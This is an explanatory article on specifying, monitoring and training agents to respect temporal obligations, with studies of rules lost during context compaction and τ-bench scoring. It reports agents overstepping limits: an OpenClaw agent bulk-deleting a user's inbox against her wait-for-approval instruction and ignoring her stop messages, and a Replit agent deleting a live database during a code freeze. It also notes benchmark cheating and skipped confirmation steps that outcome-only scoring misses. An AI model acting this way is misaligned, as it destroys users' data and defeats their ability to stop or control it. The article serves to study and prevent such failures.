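# Training language model agents to respect obligations that unfold over time

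## Obligations over time and how they are written down

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling outside programs, known as tools, and reading their results until it finishes or gives up. Each request to a tool, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, is a tool call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives travel booking and hardware procurement as typical work for such agents. Work of this kind usually comes with a manual written in ordinary language for human staff. Some rules in a manual apply to one action at a time, such as a ban on refunds above 500 dollars. Others, called temporal obligations, govern how actions follow one another, such as getting the customer's confirmation before a refund, leaving a case alone once it has closed, or answering every complaint. Whether an agent has kept a temporal obligation depends on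 the order, timing or persistence of events across the whole run, so it usually cannot be judged from a single action.

Checking such a rule requires a trace, which is a record of the agent's tool calls and their results, in order. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the step number, so one entry might be "refund; order 1182, 40 dollars; accepted; step 7". The trace leaves out the agent's reasoning. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the usual justification, that reasoning affects the outside world only through the tool calls it leads to. During a run, the trace so far is called a prefix.

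Compliance is the degree to which a trace satisfies its rules, and it is separate from task completion. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a clinical triage agent that skips a required contraindication check, which breaks the rules even if the agent's recommendation is correct.

### Kinds of obligation

Most temporal obligations in office work fall under five headings.

- **Ordering:** one event must come before another. No refund before the customer has confirmed it.
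- **Prohibition after an event:** once Y has happened, X must never happen. In a purchasing example from De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, nobody may cancel an order after it has closed.
- **Required response:** if one event happens, another must follow at some point. Every complaint gets a reply.
- **Persistence:** a rule, once in force, holds for the rest of the run or until somebody lifts it. After the legal department puts a hold on a folder, no file in it may go until the department releases the hold.
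- **Deadline:** something must happen within a stated number of steps or amount of time. The report is due by Friday.

These headings overlap. A prohibition after an event is a persistence rule that nobody can lift, and an ordering rule is a prohibition in force from the start until the earlier event occurs. Required responses and deadlines are different because they oblige the agent to do something, whereas an agent that never acts keeps every ordering rule and every prohibition. In Anand and colleagues' travel example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights on routes under 500 kilometres. An agent could satisfy both rules by checking the distance and then stopping, so the researchers add a rule that a booking must eventually succeed. They call a duty that has arisen but is still unfulfilled an "open duty". The added rule matters in practice because agents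 in their experiments sometimes never booked anything.

### The logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for specifying how concurrent computer programs should behave over infinite traces. An agent's run ends, so the relevant version here is LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi set out for finite traces in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Its smallest formulas are named events, such as *refund* or *confirm*, each true or false at a given step. A separate component, the labelling function, decides which events occurred. This can be trivial, as when it checks whether the refund tool was called, or quite hard, as when it must decide whether "sure, whatever" counts as a confirmation. Formulas are then evaluated on whatever labels it produces.

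Formulas combine events with the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with operators about time:

- **X p**, "next": there is a next step, and p holds there.
- **F p**, "eventually": p holds now or at some later step of the run.
- **G p**, "always": p holds now and at every later step to the end.
- **p U q**, "until": q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one.
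- **p W q**, "weak until": either p U q, or p holds all the way to the end and q need never happen.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. At the trace's last step, X p is false for any p because there is no next step. A weak form of next, written X_w p, is true there for any p.

The office rules, deadlines aside, then look like this:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
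| No refund before a confirmation | ¬refund W confirm |
| No cancellation after the order has closed | G(close → G ¬cancel) |
| Every complaint gets a reply | G(complaint → F reply) |
| No deletion from the hold until its release | G((hold ∧ ¬release) → (¬delete W release)) |

*Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of formulas for common requirements from Specification Patterns, already contains all four shapes. Deadlines need operators with a time bound, such as "eventually, within three steps".

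A small change to a formula can greatly change which behavior it permits. If the refund rule used the ordinary until, ¬refund U confirm, it would also require a confirmation to arrive. An agent that correctly issues no refund because the customer said no would then violate the rule. The complaint formula is looser than it seems. Three complaints followed by a single reply satisfy it, because the reply comes after each of them. This may be acceptable in some offices and not in others.

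Some formulas also change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F backup means that backups keep happening forever. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it means only that the last step is a backup, because every step needs a backup at or after it and nothing comes after the last step. A run with fifty backups that ends with an email therefore fails, while a run whose only backup is its final call passes. F G backup, "from some point on, always a backup", has the same meaning on a finite trace. Putting an "if … then" between the two operators, as in the complaint rule, avoids the problem.

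### From a formula to a machine

A computer can check whether a trace satisfies a formula by turning the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states. The machine begins in a start state and reads the trace one event at a time. The current state and the event determine the next state. Some states are accepting, and the trace satisfies the formula if the machine is in one of them when the trace ends. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026, *DeepDFA*). In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though in practice it is often small.

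The states are less mysterious than they sound. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, work with "progression", which rewrites a formula after each step into whatever part of it the rest of the run must still satisfy. An automaton state can be thought of as one such remainder. Take ¬refund W confirm and read one event in the middle of a run:

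- If the event is a confirmation, nothing remains to check. The remainder is "true", and stays so.
- If the event is a refund, no continuation can help. The remainder is "false", and stays so.
- If the event is anything else, say a database lookup, the remainder is ¬refund W confirm again, unchanged.

That gives three states: unconfirmed, confirmed and violated. The first two are accepting, since a run with no refund doesn't break the rule. The confirmed state has no exit, so one confirmation covers every refund for the rest of the run, which is probably not what most people mean when they write "get confirmation before issuing a refund".

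The stricter rule, a fresh confirmation for each refund, also needs three states, and the same names will do. The machine differs in a single arrow. In the confirmed state, a refund now uses up the confirmation and sends the machine back to unconfirmed. Here are both machines on a run in which the customer confirms once and the agent issues two refunds:

| Step | Event | One confirmation covers all | Fresh confirmation for each |
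|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
| 1 | confirm | confirmed | confirmed |
| 2 | refund A | confirmed | unconfirmed |
| 3 | refund B | confirmed | violated |

The first machine accepts the run and the second rejects it. Both read the same trace, but they encode different rules, and the English sentence fits either one.

LTLf can also express the stricter rule. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) lists it as "alternate precedence", one of the templates of Declare, a language for business process rules. The paper's formula uses operators that refer to the past and requires a confirmation before each refund, with no other refund in between. The rule can also be written with only future operators as (¬refund W confirm) ∧ G(refund → X_w(¬refund W confirm)), which applies the simple rule at the start and again after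 every refund.

Even this may miss what the office wants. If a customer confirms two refunds in advance, in separate messages, the machine still rejects the second refund, because a confirmation that arrives in the confirmed state changes nothing. It is probably better to tie each confirmation to a particular order. Anand and colleagues do the equivalent for routes, so that a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not clear a booking for Toronto–Montreal. Their method amounts to one copy of the rule per route. With one copy of ¬refund W confirm per order, the two-refund run would break the rule for order B if the customer's single message named only order A, and would break no rule if the message named both orders.

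Building the automaton before the run can take too long when a manual adds dozens of rules at once. Winkler and colleagues compared this approach with progressing the formula step by step during the run. The stepwise method handled 18% more of their benchmarks, because large formulas made the automaton construction time out, but the prebuilt automaton was about twice as fast on benchmarks that both methods finished. If formulas can compare quantities from one step to the next, no algorithm can solve the monitoring problem in general. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping counters outside the formula, which then contains only a yes-or-no event such as "total refunded is within the limit".

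### What a prefix can settle

A program that watches the run as it happens can report a violation of the fresh-confirmation rule at step 3, or block the second refund before it goes through. A prefix of the run is enough to detect a forbidden act, because no later event can repair the breach.

The duty to reply to every complaint eventually can be written as G(complaint → F reply). Its automaton has two states, "nothing owed" and "reply owed", and no violated state. A complaint moves it to "reply owed" and a reply moves it back. However long the agent delays, it could still reply, so no prefix of the run proves that it has broken the rule. The breach becomes certain only if the run ends with the automaton in "reply owed".

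De Giacomo and colleagues determine which verdicts a range of Declare templates can reach before a run ends. A response rule never reaches a final verdict during the run. A refund without confirmation permanently breaks an ordering rule such as "confirm before refunding", and a confirmation permanently satisfies it. One cancellation permanently breaks the rule "no cancellation after closing", but a monitor can't confirm that the agent kept the rule until the run ends. Monitors therefore use four verdicts, to distinguish breaches that later events could repair from those they could not. Elkoussy and Perez use this difference to separate rules that a program can enforce during a run, by blocking the offending call, from rules about things that must eventually happen, which it can check only once the trace is complete.

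Rules can become impossible to satisfy together before any one of them is violated. For example, a second rule might forbid replying on a case after closing it, G(close → G ¬reply). If a complaint comes in and the agent closes the case without replying, each rule can still be satisfied on its own, but no continuation can satisfy both. A monitor that tracks each rule separately will miss this until the run ends or a late reply breaks the closing rule. A monitor that builds a single automaton for the conjunction detects the conflict as soon as the agent closes the case, and De Giacomo and colleagues give this early detection as the reason for monitoring all the constraints together.

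Obligations are easier to check in training than live, because a run can be scored after it ends, using the full trace. An unanswered complaint is then as easy to penalize as a forbidden refund.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and scoring. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the learner's policy, which is how it chooses actions, to increase total reward. For a language model agent, the policy is the model itself and the actions are the text it produces, including tool calls. Training raises or lowers the probability of each token, the small unit of text that the model generates one at a time. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, in which, as Umili and colleagues explain, the reward and the chances of each next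 state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

Temporal obligations do not fit that setting as it stands. Suppose the state is the company's order database, which does not record the confirmations customers send by chat. The agent is about to issue refund B. In one run the customer confirmed again after refund A, and in another nobody asked the customer to. The database and the action are the same in both runs, so any reward computed from them is also the same. But the fresh-confirmation rule allows the refund only in the first run. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves the general result that, for some combinations of environment and task, no reward function of the current state expresses the task.

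Adding the missing part of the history to the state solves this problem. For the refund rule, that part is only the automaton's state, which is "unconfirmed", "confirmed" or "violated". A reward computed from the database and this label can differ between the two refunds. Reward machines, which are automata that output rewards as they move between states, are based on this idea.

A language model usually has the whole conversation in its input, at least until the surrounding software replaces older messages with a short summary to save space (compaction). The scoring code is more likely to lack this history. A scorer that inspects only the final database, or only the latest call, cannot reward the model for following the fresh-confirmation rule.

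### Group relative policy optimization

Several attempts to train agents on temporal rules use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops that model and compares attempts with each other.

For one task, the current model produces a group of G attempts, and a scorer gives each a reward, r₁ to r_G. The advantage of attempt i is

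A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training then makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The objective caps how much any one update gains from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

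Suppose four attempts at a refund task get compliance scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the fully compliant attempt, discourages the worst one, and does neither for the two in between. Many GRPO set-ups instead use all-or-nothing rewards from an automatic verifier, as described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The same attempts would then score 1, 0, 0 and 0, with advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so training would discourage the half-compliant attempts as strongly as the worst one.

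In GRPO, only the relative scores within a group of attempts matter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO needs many samples per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so an attempt that broke most of its rules can get the same reinforcement as a perfect one if the other attempts did worse. If all four attempts break the rule equally, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A rule that the untrained model almost never keeps is therefore hard to learn from all-or-nothing scores, which is a good argument for partial credit.

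In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. On the run "confirm, refund A, refund B", a low score makes the proper confirmation less likely along with the improper second refund. *DeepSeekMath* tried a variant that scores each reasoning step and credits a token only with the steps that end at or after it. This variant did better on mathematics than scoring only at the end of the attempt. Temporal rules seem to suit it, at least where the violation is a forbidden act, because the automaton identifies the step at which the violation occurred.

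In the same experiments, the most common answer among several samples was right more often after training, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. The paper interprets this as reinforcement learning making good answers more frequent without adding much fundamental ability. If that carries over from mathematics to procedures, GRPO can make an agent that sometimes asks for confirmation ask more reliably, but it will do much less for an agent that never asks.

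## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: a standing instruction lost during the task

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. In February 2026 it began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue described the incident in posts on X, quoted in Willison (2026).

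Yue had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on what she called her toy inbox, for weeks according to Goldman (2026) in *Fortune*. In her real inbox, which was far larger, the agent started trashing messages in bulk. One command carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent to describe what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed it there. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox.

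The instruction can be written as the formula ¬delete W approve, which has the same form as the refund rule. The first deletion violated it permanently.

### How far Yue's diagnosis holds

Yue's posts and screenshot document the instruction, the deletions and the stop messages. She attributed the deletions to compaction, writing that the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction at that point. The summary that replaced the conversation would show whether she is right, but the screenshot includes only commands and messages.

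Yue's account seems to conflict with Gizmodo's report that the agent afterwards acknowledged remembering the rule and said that it had "violated" it. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its earlier behavior is text that it generates later. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue asked the agent what had happened given her orders to wait, so it could have picked up the rule from her question.

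Compaction doesn't obviously explain the ignored stop messages either, since Yue sent them while the deletions were already under way. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a message that says only "stop". All of her messages contained other words, which may be why none of them worked.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-staged the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 messages (about 157,000 tokens) and nearly the same instruction. When the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it with OpenClaw's summarization prompt. A scripted user then wrote things like "keep going" and never approved a deletion.

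No session deleted anything before compaction, but 30 of 100 did afterwards. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and 28 of those (37%) deleted emails, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) that still had it. In one of the 28, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions branch off only 20 separate runs. Still, Yue's explanation is probably right, or at least describes something that happens easily with OpenClaw's own prompt.

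### A code freeze that the user kept repeating

An agent can also break a rule that its user has only just repeated. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nothing was to change without permission. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database. He wrote in a post on 18 July that it did so "during a code freeze and shutdown" (reproduced in SFist, 2025). Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted ignoring a directive that read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent listed records on 1,206 executives among the losses.

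Lemkin says the agent violated the freeze again seconds after he posted about it, according to a report from The Register preserved in the AI Incident Database. The report also quotes him as saying he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something. That remark may not be about the freeze, because it follows his account of a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

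Compaction is unlikely to explain why an agent breaks a rule that the user keeps repeating. Replit's main fix also addressed databases rather than memory. According to SaaStr, Replit apps had used one database for both testing and live customer data, and within 72 hours the company's chief executive announced that it would separate the two. Separating them limits what an agent can destroy during development, even if it ignores a freeze.

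### What happens when the summary drops the rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, built a benchmark called ConstraintRot to isolate the effect of compaction. Early in each test session, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Ordinary work then fills the context, and at the end the user asks for something that breaks the rule, such as sending a contract draft to an outside lawyer. The agent responds with a single tool call, and a program checks it for the forbidden effect, here a recipient outside the company's domain. Chen ran nine tasks on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 1,323 episodes, with 189 in each of seven conditions.

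No model broke the rule while it was visible in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. GLM-5.1 stayed at 0% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 reached 59%. Without a stated rule, the models took the same action in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

Chen then used a language model to judge which summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary had kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary had dropped it. These episodes come from five of the models and include some in which Chen deliberately tried to get the rule deleted. They show only a correlation, since a difficult episode might both cause the summary to drop the rule and make the agent more likely to break it. A follow-up test on GLM-5.1 addressed this by putting the rule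 back into a summary that lacked it. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time with the original summary and never with the restored one.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points in the five tasks with company-specific rules, but by only 6 in the four with general safety norms. The company rules were no email to outsiders, English only, status reports through one channel, deployments in one region, and no purchase above 100 dollars. The safety norms included not deleting a production database and not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to disclose a social security number even without a rule against it, but their training doesn't cover this particular company's 100-dollar cap on purchases. Yue's instruction belongs with the company rules, because deleting old newsletters is a normal thing for an email assistant to do.

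Where the rule was stored also mattered. Agent software usually leaves the system message, the operator's standing text at the top of the input, out of compaction. Chen tested three models with the same company rules in different places. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, but they rose by 50 points when it was in a user's message, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. Saving a rule to memory is a popular remedy, and Yue's agent tried it after the incident by writing her rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware notes that the file's contents survive compaction. In Chen's test, however, the memory entry was part of the conversation and was compacted with everything else, so a memory file helps only if the software loads it again after compaction.

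Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company rules and 15 episodes per pairing. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation.

| Summarizer | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked immune in the main experiment, but it broke the rule about half the time when given a summary from DeepSeek, so its good record came from its own summaries. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the acting model, which is a little too strong. The summarizer has the larger effect, but the acting model clearly has one too, since the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted.

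Chen tested a remedy called "constraint pinning", in which the software keeps a word-for-word copy of the rule outside the conversation and reinserts it after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and each reinsertion added about 47 tokens. The agents did not become overcautious, completing 99% of similar but permitted requests, such as emailing a colleague inside the company.

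These were short sessions with harsh compaction. When Chen allowed 300 words for the summary, 88% of summaries kept the rule and 7% of episodes had a violation. At 15 words, 23% of summaries kept it and 28% of episodes had a violation. The 30% figure is therefore not an estimate for any particular product, but Chen found the same failure in existing agent software. With the summarization component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%.

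### How often summaries lose rules

Wang and colleagues measured how often rules are lost in much longer sessions. Their test suite, ConPACT, places one of 15 standing instructions at the start of a long history, usually 100,000 tokens, and checks whether the instruction is still there after compaction. On average, only 17% of instructions remained.

That average covers eight compaction methods in three kinds of session, with results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods cut text instead of summarizing it, which lowers the average. But GPT-5.4-mini alone, using OpenClaw's summarization prompt, kept 98% of instructions in research sessions and under 7% in long chats on many topics. That prompt already has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, so asking for them is evidently not enough. In a separate test on the chats, explicitly asking for every standing instruction to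 be preserved raised retention from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) studied stronger models on tasks that take hours. One of its benchmarks, ProgramBench, asks an agent to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Three rules against cheating forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting an implementation that derives from the original or wraps it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary draws on the previous one, so later summaries don't restore a dropped rule.

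Some of that rise may come from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. At the lowest compaction threshold, the Claude runs had about five compactions each and the Codex runs had about 28, so the averages for late summaries come mostly from the models that lose more rules.

None of this changed task scores much. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no measurable difference in scores between early, frequent compaction and late, rare compaction. Frequent compaction did lower GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark, PaperBench, from about 0.60 to 0.38. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agent's ability to reread its own files when it forgets its progress. It can't recover a ban on internet access this way, because the ban exists only in the conversation. Whether losing the rules led to cheating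 is unclear, because in these runs the cheating started before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, where results looked better than in either set of experiments. Users had stated 269 constraints, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped only 6% of requirements about what to build, but they dropped 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent may touch, which are the kinds of rule that matter here.

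### Rules that fade while still in view

A rival explanation for why agents forget instructions is that a rule loses influence on the model as the conversation grows, even if nothing deletes it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this without compaction. Models worked through a scripted debugging session under eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time.

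Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. Many office rules are prohibitions, so this would be a problem if it is true in general, but the evidence is thin. The study covers 12 models but has results for individual rules on only four, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no fading. In the other three, the decline is mostly in compliance with the ban on bullet points. Mistral also started using forbidden code blocks, but compliance with the bans on headers, first-person pronouns and the word "however" stayed around 90% or higher nearly throughout. Qwen 3.5 also failed at a requirement, leaving out a mandatory closing tag in more than half of its responses at every depth. Gamage attributes the fading to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text, but the study didn't measure attention. Gamage grants that requirements may persist simply because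 the model keeps seeing its own compliant responses and copies them.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence for fading, and they also tested what happens when the whole history stays in place. They put a rule at the start of a 100,000-token history of tool use and asked the model to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant response. It chose the compliant one 65% of the time, compared with 46% when there was no rule. When the rule came after a compacted summary, just before the question, the figure was above 95%. The rule therefore had only about a third as much effect when it was far back in the history as when it was recent. Chen saw no fading, but the uncompressed history in that test was only 5,900 tokens.

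An instruction can both fade and be deleted, and in long sessions the two effects probably add up. Deletion of the instruction better explains the inbox case, because in the re-staged version the agent followed Yue's instruction for 100,000 tokens and started deleting emails only after the summary.

### What training could repair

Training can't let the acting model read an instruction that is no longer in its input, but it can give the model habits that don't depend on that instruction. Chen's safety norms survived compaction almost intact because models have already learned to refuse the actions those norms prohibit. A trained habit of asking before any bulk deletion might similarly have saved Yue's inbox. This won't work for a spending limit or an approved deployment region, which differ between companies and change over time.

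The acting model could also learn to give more weight to rules that are still in its input. When Wang and colleagues reran their inbox test with the instruction restated right after the compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Chen's result of 0% with the rule re-inserted comes from a single tool call just after the compaction, whereas the inbox sessions could continue for hundreds of turns. The Replit agent's failures probably also involved rules that were still in its input. A compliance score on the trace could detect and penalize all of these violations.

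Training the summarizer addresses the cause of rule loss more directly. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve recent models as summarizers on tasks that a fixed agent had solved in all three attempts. When summaries replaced the history, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, ranging from 46% with the worst summarizer to 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. The benchmark measures task completion, not rule-keeping, but the results suggest that training could improve summarizing. Some developers already train for it. Salle and colleagues cite Cursor, a maker of coding tools that includes the summarizing step in its model's reinforcement learning.

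The effect of such training depends largely on what it rewards. In the ProgramBench runs, summaries lost most of the rules with no measurable effect on the task score, so a reward based on that score alone would do little to make a summarizer keep them. If a rule makes the task harder, as a ban on internet access does, that reward might even favor dropping it. Adding a reward for compliance would encourage the summarizer to keep the rules, provided that the training runs are long enough to include a compaction and a later occasion to break a rule. GRPO would then apply the low score of any attempt that ended in a violation to the tokens of the summary as well. None of these studies tried this.

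Keeping the rule in the model's context requires no training and has produced the best results so far. The hard part is recognizing rules, since users mention them in passing. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrived and add any standing instruction to a list. The software then attached the list to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions, and the acting model chose the compliant response in 93% to 96% of cases.

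As Wang and colleagues describe it, however, the small model adds rules to the list and skips duplicates but never removes anything. If Yue had approved the deletions and a later compaction had dropped her approval, the list would still have included the instruction to wait, and the agent would have had no record that she had approved. For a rule of the form ¬delete W approve, the software has to preserve both the rule's wording and the automaton's state, which records whether approval has been given, across the compaction. A program that tracks this state outside the model could also block deletions before approval.

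## τ-bench and later tests of whether agents follow procedures

The inbox and code-freeze cases each involved one instruction from one user. A company that gives an agent a whole manual needs to know how often the agent follows all of it. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. Much of the work on procedures starts from τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the company Sierra.

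In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an online shop or an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's tools can change it. The agent's system message contains the company's policy in ordinary English. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one, the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money.

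Several rules in the shop's policy are temporal obligations. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. Before it cancels, changes, returns or exchanges anything, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". It may call the exchange tool only once per order, so it must collect all the items first. The tools enforce some rules by returning an error, but an agent can skip the identification or the "yes" without triggering one.

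When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. The attempt scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The database comparison works because the designers wrote each customer's instruction so that the policy allows only one final state, however the conversation goes.

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved 61% of the 115 retail tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the system message, the retail score fell by only 4.4 points, so most of the retail successes came from common sense about how shops work. Airline rules about baggage and cancellations are more arbitrary, and removing the policy cut the airline score from 33% to 11%.

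### Succeeding every time

An agent that usually follows the policy may still be unfit to issue refunds. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If c out of n runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, for example, six of the ten possible pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works, but a correct fifth refund doesn't make up for four bad ones.

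An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds twice in a row 81% of the time (0.9²) and five times in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To succeed five times in a row 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 98% on each attempt.

How fast pass^k falls as k grows depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has a pass^5 of 90%, the same as its average success rate. GPT-4o solved retail tasks 61% of the time on average. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it had always failed the same tasks and solved the rest, and about 2% if it had been equally likely to solve every task. The measured figure was just under 25%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

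Pass^k is probably also the better measure of what GRPO can do for an agent. If GRPO mainly makes successful runs more frequent, as it did in mathematics, it could raise pass^k a good deal without changing pass@k.

### What the final database leaves out

Here are two runs in which a customer returns a water bottle:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find customer by email | find customer by email |
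| 2 | look up order | look up order |
| 3 | list details, get a "yes" | file return |
| 4 | file return | (end) |
| Final database | return requested | return requested |

Run B breaks the rule ¬return W confirm at step 3. Both runs leave the same database, so both score 1 if the agent also mentions the required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and give a return without confirmation as an example.

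The "yes" is a chat message, so the two runs contain the same three tool calls in the same order. A labelling function therefore has to read the conversation as well as the tool calls to catch the breach.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench case in which an agent opened an order and disclosed its details without first establishing who the customer was. The omission is visible in the tool calls but not in the database, because looking up an order doesn't change the database. Kamath and colleagues also checked frontier models' behavior against τ-bench's tool-use rules and measured conformance of 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5 without outside enforcement.

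A breach that changes the outcome does show up in the final state. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. GPT-4o exchanged one of them immediately, which used up the order's only exchange, so it could not exchange the other and the run failed. A refund to the wrong card would also fail because the final state would be wrong. But confirmation and identification rules exist mainly to catch problems such as a misheard order number or an impostor. In a test where the customer is always genuine and wants the return, an agent can skip these rules and still pass.

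### Newer versions of τ-bench

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which both the agent and the customer have tools. For example, a phone might have no data connection because airplane mode is on. The agent can see the customer's account, but only the customer can look at the phone or change its settings, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. The researchers combined small faults like this one into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. In June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of them, o4-mini 42% and GPT-4.1 34%. Scores were around 20 points higher when the agent could operate the phone itself.

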